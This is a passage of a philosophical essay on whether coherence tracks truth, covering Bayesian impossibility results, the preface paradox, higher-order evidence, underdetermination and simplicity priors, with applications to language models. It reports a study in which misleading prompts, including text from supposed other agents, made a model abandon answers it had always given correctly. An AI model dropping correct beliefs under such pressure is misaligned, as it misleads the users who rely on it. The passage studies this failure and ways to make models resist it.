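However, this ignores the fact that Rick's report is evidence. Suppose that Tweety is one of 1,000 animals: 4 penguins, 1 other flightless bird, 95 birds that fly, 850 other animals that can't fly and 50 that can. Each person is ten times as likely to make a report if it is true, and they report independently. After the first two reports, the probability that both are true is

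5 / (5 + 945 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.01) = 0.05

The 945 animals are the ones that would make exactly one of the reports false. After Rick's report, the probability that all three are true is

4 / (4 + 1 × 0.1 + 945 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.001) ≈ 0.29

So the more detailed story is almost six times as probable, even though it was less probable before anyone spoke. Unlike in the Linda problem, each detail here has a source. If Jane had invented the penguin to make her story more convincing, Klein and Warfield would be right. The same applies to a model that fills in details without evidence.

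### The impossibility results

To find out whether mutual support generally goes with truth, we need a way to measure it. Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, compares two candidates. One is the overlap between the claims:

P(A and B) / P(A or B)

The other, due to Tomoji Shogenji, compares the probability of the claims together with what it would be if they were unrelated:

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

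By its own credences, the swapped model's picture of the weather is about as coherent as that of the model that matches the record. In the model that matches the record, a falling barometer and rain have an overlap of 0.30 / 0.46 = 0.65 and a Shogenji score of 2.08, where 1 would mean they were unrelated. In the swapped model, a falling barometer and dry weather have an overlap of 0.36 / 0.55 = 0.65 and a Shogenji score of 1.76.

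That comparison is unfair to defenders of coherence, who say only that greater mutual support makes claims more probable when other things are equal. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, prove that even this can't be true in general. They show that four assumptions are inconsistent:

- The more coherent a set of reported claims is, the more confident we should be that they are all true, other things being equal.
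- Coherence applies to sets of claims of any size.
- For any two sets, one is at least as coherent as the other.
- Coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims and their combinations.

The proof gives coherence every advantage. The sources are independent and all equally reliable, and each report is at least some evidence for its claim. Let r be 1 minus the ratio of the probability of a report if the claim is false to its probability if the claim is true. A source with r = 0.9 is therefore ten times as likely to report a claim if it is true, and a source with r = 0.5 is twice as likely. If aᵢ is the initial probability that exactly i of the n claims are false, then after the reports

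P(all true) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁(1 − r) + a₂(1 − r)² + … + aₙ(1 − r)ⁿ)

Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of three claims that have the same initial probability of being entirely true.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| All three true | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Exactly one false | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Exactly two false | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| All three false | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| All true, given reports with r = 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
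| All true, given reports with r = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Good sources rarely make two mistakes, so with r = 0.9 the main danger is a single false claim, which is more likely in set A. With poorer sources, two false claims become a serious possibility, which counts more against set B. A measure that ranks A as more coherent therefore fails when the sources are good, and one that ranks B as more coherent fails when they are poor. Bovens and Hartmann think the weakest assumption is that we can always rank two sets by coherence, so perhaps neither A nor B is more coherent.

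Olsson notices another way out, which is to give both sets the same score. His own theorem shows what this costs in a simpler case, where two independent witnesses make the same claim. Each witness is either completely reliable or guesses at random, and we know only the probability q that a witness is reliable. If the claim has an initial probability of h, its probability after both reports is

(h + q(1 − h))² / (h + q²(1 − h))

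If two witnesses accuse the same person and there are 20 equally likely suspects, the initial probability of guilt, h, is 0.05. With four suspects, h is 0.25. When each witness has a probability q of 0.5 of knowing who is guilty rather than guessing, the accusation is more likely to be true with 20 suspects (0.96) than with four (0.89), because two guessers would seldom pick the same name out of 20. When q is 0.1, the accusation is less likely to be true with 20 suspects (0.35) than with four (0.41), because the witnesses are probably guessing and the low initial probability matters more.

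Shogenji's measure gives a score of 20 to the agreement about 20 suspects and 4 to the other, so it ranks them wrongly when q is 0.1. A measure with the opposite ranking would be wrong when q is 0.5. Olsson proves that any measure that distinguishes between cases of this kind will fail for some value of q. The theorem doesn't apply to overlap, which is 1 for every perfect agreement, but for the same reason overlap can't help anyone decide which accusation to believe. Overlap also ranks Bovens and Hartmann's sets wrongly when the sources are good, since it is 0.11 for set A and 0.05 for set B, although B is more likely to be true.

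Olsson's theorem lets the initial probability vary, while Bovens and Hartmann's holds it fixed. Both theorems hold because the probability of a set of claims depends partly on how the reports came about, whereas these measures depend only on what the claims are.

### What defenders can still say

Coherence can still be a useful guide to truth, even though it sometimes fails. Staffan Angere's computer simulations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, found that the more coherent set of beliefs is also the more probable one in most cases, for almost all established measures of coherence. Mutual support can also be evidence that the sources are reliable, at least in simple cases of agreeing witnesses, although Stefan Schubert proved that there is no measure on which greater coherence always indicates greater reliability.

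Other defenders argue that Olsson and Bovens and Hartmann held the wrong conditions fixed. Their theorems don't apply if different conditions are held fixed. But someone could keep adding conditions until coherence is linked to truth by definition, which wouldn't help anyone judge a real set of beliefs.

The most practical reply is that when new evidence makes our beliefs fit together less well, we can treat this as a warning that the evidence may be flawed. Trpin and Justin, in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, give an example where this worked. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that traveled faster than light. The result was statistically very strong, but many physicists suspected an error because it conflicted with relativity. Investigators eventually found a faulty cable connection.

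The same attitude can also prolong a mistake. Robert Millikan's 1913 value for the charge of the electron was slightly wrong because he used an incorrect figure for the viscosity of air. Later experimenters often obtained better values but tended to dismiss them as outliers, and the correct value took decades to gain acceptance.

Trpin and Justin built a simulation to find out when the warning helps. Its world has four features: clouds, rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. The simulated agents know which features influence which, but must learn the probabilities from 100 observations in each of 50 rounds. Ordinary agents accept every new estimate. Agents with a coherence filter compare the most probable state of the world before and after each update, and reject the update if it makes that state less coherent. Trpin and Justin then measured how far each agent's probabilities were from the true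 ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match.

When random errors affected 30% of the recorded values and the agents started close to the truth, those with the filter finished 0.59 closer to it. Such errors don't cancel out. If it rains 80% of the time, an observer who is wrong 30% of the time will record rain only 62% of the time. When only 5% of the values were wrong, the filter made little difference, and it usually did slight harm if the agents started with inaccurate beliefs.

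In the cases with biased evidence, some of the observations came from a different world, as if a sprinkler company had funded studies to downplay the effect of rain on grass. The filter never helped noticeably in these cases, and it left some agents up to 0.14 further from the truth. In one case, an ordinary agent moved steadily towards the truth while an agent with the filter moved away from it, apparently because the filter was accepting misleading evidence and rejecting good evidence.

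The benefit in the noisy world may have little to do with coherence. An agent that starts near the truth and rejects most bad evidence will stay near the truth, whatever its reason for rejecting the evidence. Trpin and Justin attribute the benefit to the filter's conservatism. They compared only these two kinds of agent, so it is unclear whether an agent that rejected updates at random would have done as well.

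### Thirty identical answers from one model

If a language model gives the same answer 30 times, that is much weaker evidence than the same answer from 30 independent sources. Every answer comes from the same network and the same training text, so an error in either can appear in all of them. Repetition rules out an answer that the model picked at random, but not one that it learned from a common mistake. Agreement between different models is better evidence, but they aren't fully independent either if they learned from many of the same web pages.

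Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested whether a model keeps such repeated answers when the prompt is misleading. They found 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading text to the prompt, its accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%. For instance, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis when other supposed agents in the conversation favored Palis.

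They proposed a better test, which also asks about related facts. Their score for a belief multiplies how often the model answers the original question correctly by the geometric mean of how often it answers each of m related questions correctly:

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

A model scores 0.6 on a fact if it always answers the original question correctly but gets two related questions right 90% and 40% of the time. The dataset contains 2,000 facts with about eight related questions each. For each of four models, Xu and colleagues took the facts the model always answered correctly and compared the lowest-scoring 35% with the highest-scoring 35%. The table gives the accuracy for each group after other supposed agents had promoted or discussed a wrong answer. Before this, accuracy was at least 99% in every group.

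| Model | Lowest-scoring facts | Highest-scoring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.8% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 77.3% | 88.1% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 71.4% | 81.3% |

All four models are small by current standards. In the Qwen2.5 series, the gap was similar in models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, with no clear trend as size increased.

Changing an answer when others disagree isn't always irrational, because their opinions may be evidence. But some of the misleading text contained only true statements about someone else, such as facts about Leibniz when the answer was Newton. Those facts give a model no reason to change its answer.

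The results show that a model's correct beliefs are more stable when it also answers related questions correctly, but not that consistent beliefs are more likely to be true. Every belief in the comparison was true to begin with, and the score counts correct answers to the related questions, so a model with a consistent but false account of Viana's career would score badly.

### Consistency checks on forecasters

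Forecasts are a better test of the connection, because once the outcomes are known, researchers can check whether the more consistent forecasts were also more accurate. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests on stock returns, the more coherent models tended to forecast more accurately.

The accuracy argument gives some reason to expect this, but the improvement it guarantees can be tiny. A more likely explanation is that stronger models are better at both forecasting and keeping their answers consistent. If so, making a weak model consistent wouldn't make it forecast as well as a stronger one.

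Ranking individual forecasters by consistency can also put a worse one first. The inconsistent weather model makes much better daily forecasts than the swapped model, even though it fails a check that the swapped model passes. Passing a check is weak evidence that the forecasts are right, although failing one does prove that something is wrong.

### Making a model's beliefs consistent

If a model contradicts itself, making it consistent means giving up at least one belief, and the result is more accurate only if it gives up the right one. *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference* (Huntsman and Thomas, 2025) describes a method that divides claims into those to accept and those to reject, keeping claims that fit together on the same side as far as possible. In an example about the Netherlands, one of the highest-scoring divisions accepts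 that The Hague is the capital, that parliament is there and that the prime minister lives there. The capital is actually Amsterdam, but a division that accepts this and the true locations of parliament and the prime minister scores slightly lower.

The division also doesn't determine which side to accept, because swapping the two sides leaves the score unchanged. Huntsman and Thomas note that the usual solution is to give priority to data, such as direct observations. In effect, this uses consistency with observation to decide how to make the beliefs internally consistent.

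*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for repairing a language model's beliefs. The system adds a layer that works backwards from each possible answer to the model's related beliefs, then uses a formal reasoner to minimize the contradictions among them. This raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points without harming overall accuracy. It also usefully gave each answer a chain of reasons, but a large gain in consistency evidently doesn't have to bring a similar gain in accuracy.

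More recent work trains models to be consistent. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on the correct answers for 100 facts it had got wrong. They then froze one copy of the model and trained a second copy to give the same answers as the frozen one, whatever text came before the question. When that text was misleading, the second copy was right 60.6% of the time on average, compared with 30.9% and 33.4% for models trained on extra examples instead. Without misleading text, it was right 93.0% of the time, about the same as the frozen copy's 92.4%.

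The consistency training made true beliefs much more stable but added hardly any new ones. The true beliefs came from the earlier training on correct answers. Dragonevskiy's training against Dutch books had a similar limitation, since coherence alone often left the models uninformative. Xu and colleagues warn that their method could reinforce false beliefs even when the model sees evidence that would correct them. If the teacher had learned that Berlin is the capital of France, the same training would have taught the other copy to keep answering "Berlin", even after reading an accurate article about Paris.

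## When the evidence supports inconsistent beliefs

When a model contradicts itself, its evidence usually favors one of the conflicting beliefs, but sometimes the evidence seems to support all of them. The model would then have to either hold inconsistent beliefs or disregard some of its evidence, and either way it would fail the two-part definition. The best-known examples are an author who admits that her book contains mistakes and an apprentice detective who gets bad advice about her clues.

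### The preface paradox

In the preface paradox, which David Makinson introduced in 1965, the author has good evidence for each claim in her book but also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes. A weather log raises the same problem. Suppose it has 100 entries, each with a probability of 0.99 of being right, and that the mistakes are independent. The probability that the log contains no mistakes is

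0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so the probability of at least one mistake is about 0.63. A model that believes every entry and also believes that the log contains a mistake has 101 beliefs that can't all be true, although any 100 of them can.

The longer the log, the more likely it is to contain a mistake. A probability of 0.63 may seem too low for outright belief, but with 459 entries the probability of a mistake is above 0.99, so the evidence for a mistake is at least as strong as the evidence for any single entry.

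One reply is to replace beliefs with credences. Smithies takes this approach in *The Unity of Evidence and Coherence*, following David Christensen. Credences of 0.99 in each entry, 0.37 in a flawless log and 0.63 in a mistake obey the probability axioms and fit the evidence, so a model that has them meets both requirements. This is enough for a model that only outputs probabilities. But people and programs often need to treat claims as settled, and then the paradox returns. Once the log had 299 entries, a program that accepts every claim with a credence above 0.95 would accept each entry and also accept that the log contains a mistake, which is inconsistent.

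In "Accuracy, Coherence, and Evidence" (2015), Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson instead replace joint consistency with a weaker requirement on beliefs, based on the same idea as the accuracy argument for coherent credences. They count a set of judgments as defective if another set about the same claims never contains more errors and sometimes contains fewer. Suppose exactly one of three labels is correct. Accepting all three guarantees two errors, while rejecting all three guarantees only one, so accepting all three is defective. Rejecting all three is also inconsistent, but it isn't defective, because every alternative could contain more errors. For example, accepting one label and rejecting the others produces no errors if the accepted label is correct, but two if it isn't.

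Easwaran and Fitelson show that a set of beliefs passes if some coherent credences give each belief more than 0.5. The 101 beliefs about the log therefore pass. On average, about 1.37 of them are false, compared with 1.63 if the model believed instead that the log was flawless.

This requirement also excuses much simpler contradictions. Tom believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly and that he can't fly. He could coherently have a credence of two thirds in each claim, so his beliefs pass. A higher threshold solves this. If n claims can't all be true, the probabilities that they are false must add up to at least 1, so at least one claim has a credence of no more than 1 − 1/n. With a threshold of 0.95, no contradiction among fewer than 20 beliefs can pass, but inconsistent beliefs about a long log still can.

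The remaining option is to keep joint consistency and withhold some belief. Withholding belief in the entries would be drastic, because the same reasoning applies to nearly everything anyone believes without being certain. So the obvious candidate is the belief that the log contains a mistake. Worsnip, in *Evidence-Coherence Conflicts Revisited*, considers what the evidence could imply about this belief, given that it at least permits believing each entry:

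- If the evidence requires both the belief in a mistake and the belief in each entry, nobody can follow the evidence and be consistent.
- If the evidence merely permits the belief in a mistake, it permits a set of beliefs that consistency forbids.
- If the evidence forbids the belief in a mistake, something must explain why, since the claim is as probable as the entries. Worsnip thinks the only available explanation is that the belief would be inconsistent with the others.

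He concludes that, on each option, the ban on inconsistency is a separate requirement that doesn't follow from the requirement to respond to evidence. He is tempted by the second option because the first would make everyone with a reasonable number of uncertain beliefs irrational, but he wonders whether wanting to avoid that result is a good enough reason. He also warns against rejecting consistency just because each belief has good evidence. That inference works only if evidence is the only standard, which is the point in dispute.

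Worsnip does reject closure, the requirement to believe everything one's beliefs entail. A model that met it would have to believe that the log was flawless, which it considers more likely false than true. Closure therefore conflicts with another requirement of coherence, not to believe what one considers improbable. Consistency doesn't conflict with that requirement, because a model can stay consistent by declining to believe something probable, which isn't incoherent.

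In "Rationality Is Not Coherence", Nora Heinzelmann finds a similar clash among requirements on intentions. People are supposed to intend what they judge they ought to do and to keep their intentions over time, and she argues that they sometimes can't do both. She concludes that rationality means responding to reasons instead. This conclusion seems too strong for beliefs, because dropping closure, which the two-part definition never required, removes the clash and keeps the ban on contradictions.

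The definition can handle the log if it applies to credences first. Requiring outright beliefs to be jointly consistent would force a model to believe each of 459 entries but withhold judgment on an equally probable claim about them. A requirement like Easwaran and Fitelson's, with a high threshold, would be better. The drawback is that the model must not use all its beliefs together as premises, since anything follows from a contradiction. It has to track how the small doubts add up, as in Adams's rule.

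### The vicar and the clues

Worsnip's other example concerns higher-order evidence, which is evidence about what one's evidence is or what it supports. Miss Marple, a detective who is famously good at assessing evidence, searches a mansion after a murder with her great-niece Mabel. The clues don't point to anyone. But Miss Marple makes a rare mistake and tells Mabel that they support believing that the vicar did it. Worsnip's argument has four steps:

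1. Miss Marple's testimony is good evidence for a false claim, that Mabel's evidence supports the vicar's guilt.
2. The testimony supports this claim more strongly than it supports the vicar's guilt itself.
3. So in some version of the case, Mabel's total evidence requires her to believe that it decisively supports the vicar's guilt, but doesn't support believing that he is guilty.
4. It is incoherent to believe that one's evidence decisively supports a claim without believing the claim.

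In that version, Mabel can't both follow her evidence and be coherent. To defend the second step, Worsnip imagines an oracle that is infallible about what evidence supports but says nothing about anything else. If the oracle tells Mabel that her evidence supports the vicar's guilt, she can be certain of that support but not of his guilt, because evidence is sometimes misleading.

Some illustrative numbers show how the third step could work. Suppose that belief requires a probability of at least 0.90, and that Miss Marple's testimony makes it 0.95 probable that the evidence reaches this level for the vicar's guilt. Suppose also that the vicar is guilty with a probability of 0.92 if it does and 0.10 if it doesn't. The probability of his guilt is then

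0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.879

Mabel should believe that her evidence is strong enough, but at 0.879 it isn't.

A related clash occurs when someone believes a claim and also believes that their evidence doesn't support it. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, by analogy with acting against one's own judgment about what to do. The combination is strange, but both beliefs can be true, because claims about the world and claims about what one should believe don't entail each other. Field's *Embracing Incoherence* gives the example of a bicycle that you left in your shed last night in a safe neighborhood. You ought to believe that it is still there, but a thief may have taken it.

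Logical consistency and probabilistic coherence therefore don't forbid Mabel's combination. The definition's two requirements conflict here only if internal consistency also includes Worsnip's fourth step. There is some reason to include it. Sophie Horowitz points out that someone who believes a claim and also believes that their evidence doesn't support it seems entitled to conclude that they got lucky. They could then use their belief in the claim to dismiss any warning about the reasoning behind it.

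### Whether evidence can mislead about itself

Smithies denies that Mabel's case is possible. He thinks people's evidence consists of how things seem to them. If something seems so to them, it is true that it seems so, and therefore this evidence can't mislead them about what evidence they have. He also holds that truths about what a body of evidence supports are necessary, like truths of logic, and therefore have a probability of 1 on any evidence. It follows that Mabel's evidence makes it certain that the vicar's guilt is unsupported, even after Miss Marple tells her the opposite.

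Michael Titelbaum reaches a similar verdict from his "fixed-point thesis", which holds that it is never rational to have a false belief about what rationality requires, at least where the truth could be worked out without further observation. On his view, when a misleading assessment conflicts with a well-supported belief, the person should reject the assessment.

This makes the requirements compatible, but Worsnip objects that everyone would have to be certain of the right answers to some of the hardest questions in philosophy, whatever anyone told them. Smithies accepts that this ideal standard is extremely demanding and distinguishes it from a non-ideal one. Suppose Holmes and Watson have the same complicated evidence, which supports the conclusion that the butler did it, but only Holmes can tell that it does. Watson should believe this conclusion by the ideal standard, but by the non-ideal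 standard he should suspend judgment, because he knows he is bad at such cases and would often be wrong if he tried to follow the evidence.

The distinction is useful, but Smithies' claim that evidence can't mislead about itself depends on his account of what evidence is. People may have infallible evidence of how things seem to them at the moment, but a model whose evidence is a large body of text it has read can easily be wrong about what that text contained.

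Smithies holds that evidence always supports coherent beliefs. If he is right, the two requirements never conflict, but requiring internal consistency is redundant. He considers three detectives whose evidence is neutral between murder and suicide. Amy suspends judgment, Beth believes it was murder, and Carl believes both that it was murder and that it was suicide, although he knows it can't be both. Beth seems to be doing better than Carl, even though neither follows the evidence. Smithies explains this by saying that Beth probably responds well to evidence in easier cases. He sees no value in her consistency if it is only luck.

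### Living with the clash

Worsnip instead treats responding to evidence and being coherent as separate kinds of rationality. Smithies objects that this leaves no common standard for deciding which matters more. For example, a pilot works out that she has enough fuel for a scenic detour, then gets misleading evidence that lack of oxygen is impairing her thinking. Her calculation is correct, but it would be reckless to rely on it, and two unrelated standards can't explain why.

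Worsnip used to think that nothing could be said about which requirement takes priority, but now argues that coherence does in cases like Mabel's. Mabel has two excuses for not following her evidence. She can't know that it is misleading about what it supports, and she can't suspend judgment for the right reasons while believing that her evidence rules out suspending judgment. She has no such excuse for being incoherent, so in his view she ought to believe that the vicar did it. In the preface paradox, the author can know what situation she is in, so neither excuse seems to be available. If the requirements do conflict there, Worsnip sees no way to decide between them.

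His conclusion about Mabel is hard to accept, because she would be convinced of a man's guilt without enough evidence. An excuse normally explains why someone isn't to blame for breaking a rule, which is different from showing that they ought to have broken it.

According to Field, Mabel should follow her evidence about both questions and accept that her beliefs conflict. More generally, Field thinks people should believe what their evidence supports about the requirements of rationality, even when that evidence is misleading, and still comply with the true requirements. In one of her examples, two students take a course that defends a false theory of rationality. Andy ignores the arguments and rejects the theory because it seems silly. Anna studies the arguments, can't refute them and accepts the theory, but can't bring herself to form the counterintuitive beliefs it recommends. Anna has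 reasoned better than Andy, even though he is coherent and she isn't.

Field also thinks that incoherence can be a useful warning. Billy and Sanjay both spend the night reading conspiracy theories, and in the morning each reads a BBC report that contradicts them. Billy restores consistency by dismissing the report. Sanjay believes both the report and the theories, and his puzzlement gives him a reason to investigate. By the two-part definition both are irrational, although Sanjay is more likely to improve. But his advantage comes from noticing the conflict, and he could notice it without believing both the report and the theories. Field replies that suspending judgment on the report would weaken the warning and leave the conspiracy theories in a stronger position. This is a fair objection to doubting only the report, but Sanjay could instead become less confident of both.

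Others, including Nick Hughes, hold that these cases are genuine dilemmas in which people ought to do two incompatible things. Smithies objects that this contradicts standard principles about obligation, such as that whatever one ought to do is also permissible. He adds that there can be no value in satisfying requirements that are logically impossible to satisfy jointly. The two-part definition avoids the first objection because it only specifies what counts as rational, without obliging anyone to be rational. If no response meets both requirements, no response is rational, which is disappointing but not contradictory.

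### AI agents that reject their own conclusions

Akrasia has practical consequences for AI systems that check their own work. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) considers an agent that correctly concludes that a piece of software has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't identify a mistake. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion.

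A designer could make the agent drop any conclusion that its self-assessment flags as unjustified. Agolli argues that this can make the agent worse if the process that keeps or drops conclusions uses information that the self-assessment lacks. His example has 1,000 flagged conclusions, 100 from sound reasoning and 900 from unsound reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion earns one point, and keeping an unsound one loses a point. An internal signal is present for 95 of the sound conclusions and 45 of the unsound ones.

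| Which conclusions the agent keeps | Sound | Unsound | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Those with the signal | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| Those with the signal that its self-assessment approves | 38 | 1 | 37 |

The last row shows how the veto affects an agent that uses the signal. The agent's self-assessment, which relies on a separate check, is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. But the veto changes the outcome only for the 101 conclusions that the agent would otherwise keep and the self-assessment rejects, and 57 of those are sound. A self-assessment that is usually right can therefore be wrong in most of the cases where the veto changes the outcome.

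Rewarding the agent for agreement between its conclusions and its self-assessment doesn't solve the problem, because training could produce a self-assessment that approves every conclusion the agent keeps. That would discard useful information, since 44 of the 101 disputed conclusions are unsound, compared with one of the 39 approved ones. Agolli recommends treating a negative self-assessment as a reason to check a conclusion before reporting it. A negative self-assessment should force a withdrawal only if evidence shows that this improves the agent's judgment in disputed cases.

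All these figures are invented, and the result depends on them. With nine unsound conclusions for every sound one, relying on the signal is better than dropping every conclusion only if the signal is more than nine times as likely to accompany sound reasoning as unsound reasoning. In the example, it is 19 times as likely. Agolli doesn't claim that any existing system works this way. He cites a 2025 study by Orgad and others in which a probe scored 0.85 at separating a model's correct answers from its errors (0.5 is chance), while the model's own assessment scored 0.74. But that study measured whether answers were correct, and a correct answer can come from bad reasoning.

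It is also doubtful that the agent should believe the disputed conclusions. Only about 56% of them are sound, and Agolli acknowledges that this may not justify outright belief. An agent that gave each one a credence of 0.56 and sent it for checking would get the same benefits without akrasia. The example is a strong argument against forcing agreement, but weaker evidence that believing against one's own assessment is ever best.

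### What "and" commits the definition to

A standard can usefully join two independent requirements, though Smithies objects that the result is a "gerrymandered conjunction" rather than a single virtue. In logic, for example, an argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true, and nobody expects validity and truth to have a common source. A definition of this form has a more serious problem if there are situations in which nothing could satisfy it.

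Mabel's situation isn't one of these if internal consistency means only logical consistency and probabilistic coherence. She can suspend judgment about the vicar, believe that her evidence supports his guilt, and meet both requirements. The definition then allows this combination to be rational, as Field does. The same goes for an akratic AI agent, as long as its evidence supports both its conclusion and its judgment that the conclusion is unjustified. This seems better than adding a ban on akrasia, which would leave Mabel with no rational response unless Smithies or Titelbaum is right.

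Christensen describes a case that the narrow reading doesn't resolve. Someone correctly proves a theorem, then a trusted colleague tells them that the coffee they drank probably contained a drug that causes undetectable reasoning errors in 99% of people. The evidence seems to support doubting the theorem, but the axioms of probability require a credence of 1 in every logical truth. Anyone who uses the definition must either accept Smithies' view that the evidence still supports certainty, or concede that no response is fully rational. No finite system is fully coherent anyway, so the concession is only a minor problem if rationality comes in degrees. Doubting the theorem is slightly incoherent, but it is more sensible than ignoring the warning.

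## Rival models that are consistent and fit the same observations

Two weather models can make the same predictions for all 100 recorded days and different predictions for every day after that. Suppose both assign a credence of 0.75 to rain after a fall in the barometer and 0.10 without one. The steady model keeps these figures permanently. The reversal model swaps them from day 101, so that a falling barometer becomes a sign of dry weather. Both models are internally consistent, and they fit the recorded days equally well, with a log-likelihood of −42.0. But most people would think it unreasonable to rely on the reversal model, which suggests that a model can meet both requirements without being rational.

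Bayes' rule shows why the record can't help:

P(steady | record) / P(reversal | record) = [P(steady) / P(reversal)] × [P(record | steady) / P(record | reversal)]

The last ratio is 1 because the two models give the record the same probability, so the ratio of the credences stays equal to the ratio of the priors. Someone who started at a thousand to one in favor of the steady model is still at a thousand to one. Someone who gave the two models equal credence and averages their forecasts has a credence of 0.425 in rain if the barometer falls on day 101.

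Philosophers call this underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits one orange and eight apples as well as two oranges and six apples. Underdetermination is "contrastive" when rival theories fit the same evidence, which differs from Duhem's problem of which belief to blame for a failed prediction. It can be transient, meaning that new evidence could resolve it, or permanent. A few days of weather after day 100 would decide between the steady model and the reversal model. However, a model that reverses on day 200 would still fit all the observations, and after day 200 there would be others.

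### Grue emeralds, planted fossils and wiggly curves

In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future time, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but the second implies that emeralds first examined after that time will be blue.

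Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a definition mentions a time depends on the words one starts with. Suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before the time and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the time and bleen otherwise. The reversal model can be restated in the same way. If a "grall" is a fall in the barometer up to day 100 and the absence of a fall from day 101, the reversal model is the rule that rain usually follows a grall. In this vocabulary, the steady model is the one that changes on day 101. Goodman (1984) concluded that a good inductive argument needs the right categories as well as the right formal structure. But a category isn't true or false, so neither consistency nor observation can show which categories are right.

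In *Omphalos* (1857), Philip Gosse argued that God created the world recently but with signs of an earlier history, including fossils in the rocks and rings in the trees. His theory rivals the geologists' account of the past, and observation can never decide between them, because any fossil found in the future would fit both equally well.

Statisticians meet a milder form of the problem when they fit a curve to data. Suppose someone reads a rain gauge every hour during steady rain and records running totals of 0, 1.2, 1.8, 3.2 and 3.8 mm. The best straight line misses some readings by up to 0.24 mm and predicts a total of 4.88 mm an hour later. A fourth-degree polynomial passes through all five readings exactly but predicts −1 mm, an impossible total, because it fits the errors in the readings as well as the rain. This is called overfitting, and it makes a perfect fit to existing data a poor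 guide to how well a curve will predict new data.

The usual remedy is to test a model on data it hasn't learned from. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained small networks to continue wave-shaped curves. With little training data, the error on new curves first fell and then rose, ending far above the error on the training curves. A test like this would expose the polynomial in the rain gauge example but not the reversal model, because any days held back from the 100 would follow the usual pattern, which both weather models predict.

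### A preference for simpler models

The obvious addition to the definition is a preference for simplicity. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into a prior. He measured the length of a theory in bits, as if it were a computer program, and halved its prior probability for every extra bit:

prior probability of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits)

The reversal model is the steady model plus an instruction to swap the two credences on day 101. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the reversal model starts out 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 times less probable. The first 100 days of observations don't change this ratio, so the odds are still about a million to one in favor of the steady model, and the average forecast of rain after a fall on day 101 is almost exactly 0.75.

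Complicated theories are still possible under this prior, but they have to fit better to make up for their length. The model that forecasts 0.36 every day is simpler than the steady model because it doesn't use the barometer. But the record is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ times more probable under the steady model. Even if including the barometer makes the steady model 20 bits longer, it is still about 13,000 times more probable than the simpler model.

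*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals. It would weight each theory by the product of its likelihood and a Solomonoff-style prior that favors shorter theories, then answer a question by taking the weighted average of all the theories' predictions. A network trained in the ordinary way may instead assign all the probability to one of several theories that fit equally well. If two explanations of the data are equally good and only one implies that an action is harmful, a system that picks one of them may be confident that the action is safe, while the Scientist AI would give harm a probability of about 0.5.

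The example assumes the two explanations are equally long. If the one that implies harm took 20 more bits to express, the Scientist AI would put the probability of harm at about one in a million, even though both explanations fit the data equally well. So the system's caution depends heavily on how it measures length. Bengio and colleagues say the choice of language for expressing theories is important but leave it open. They also admit that nobody can consider every possible theory in practice, so a neural network would have to approximate the average over theories. Researchers have tried the paper's suggested methods only on short theories in narrow fields.

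A theory's length depends on the language it is written in, so Goodman's trick works here too. In a language with a basic word for "grall" and none for "fall", the reversal model is the shorter one, and the million to one odds could favor it instead. The problem is limited, because any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length. Switching languages therefore changes a theory's length by at most the length of the translator. That limit is reassuring when the evidence for a theory amounts to thousands of bits. But a translator can easily be longer than 20 bits, and the observations provide 0 bits of evidence for choosing between the two weather models.

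Natural languages have a word for "fall" and not for "grall" because words like "fall" have served people well. But that history fits equally well with the usual words serving us well only until day 101, so past success alone can't justify a preference for simplicity. We have to bring that preference to the evidence as an assumption, though probably nobody can do without it.

### Maximum entropy and two models of induction

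Another proposal is to assume as little as possible. The principle of maximum entropy recommends choosing, from all the credences that satisfy the known constraints, the ones with the highest value of

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

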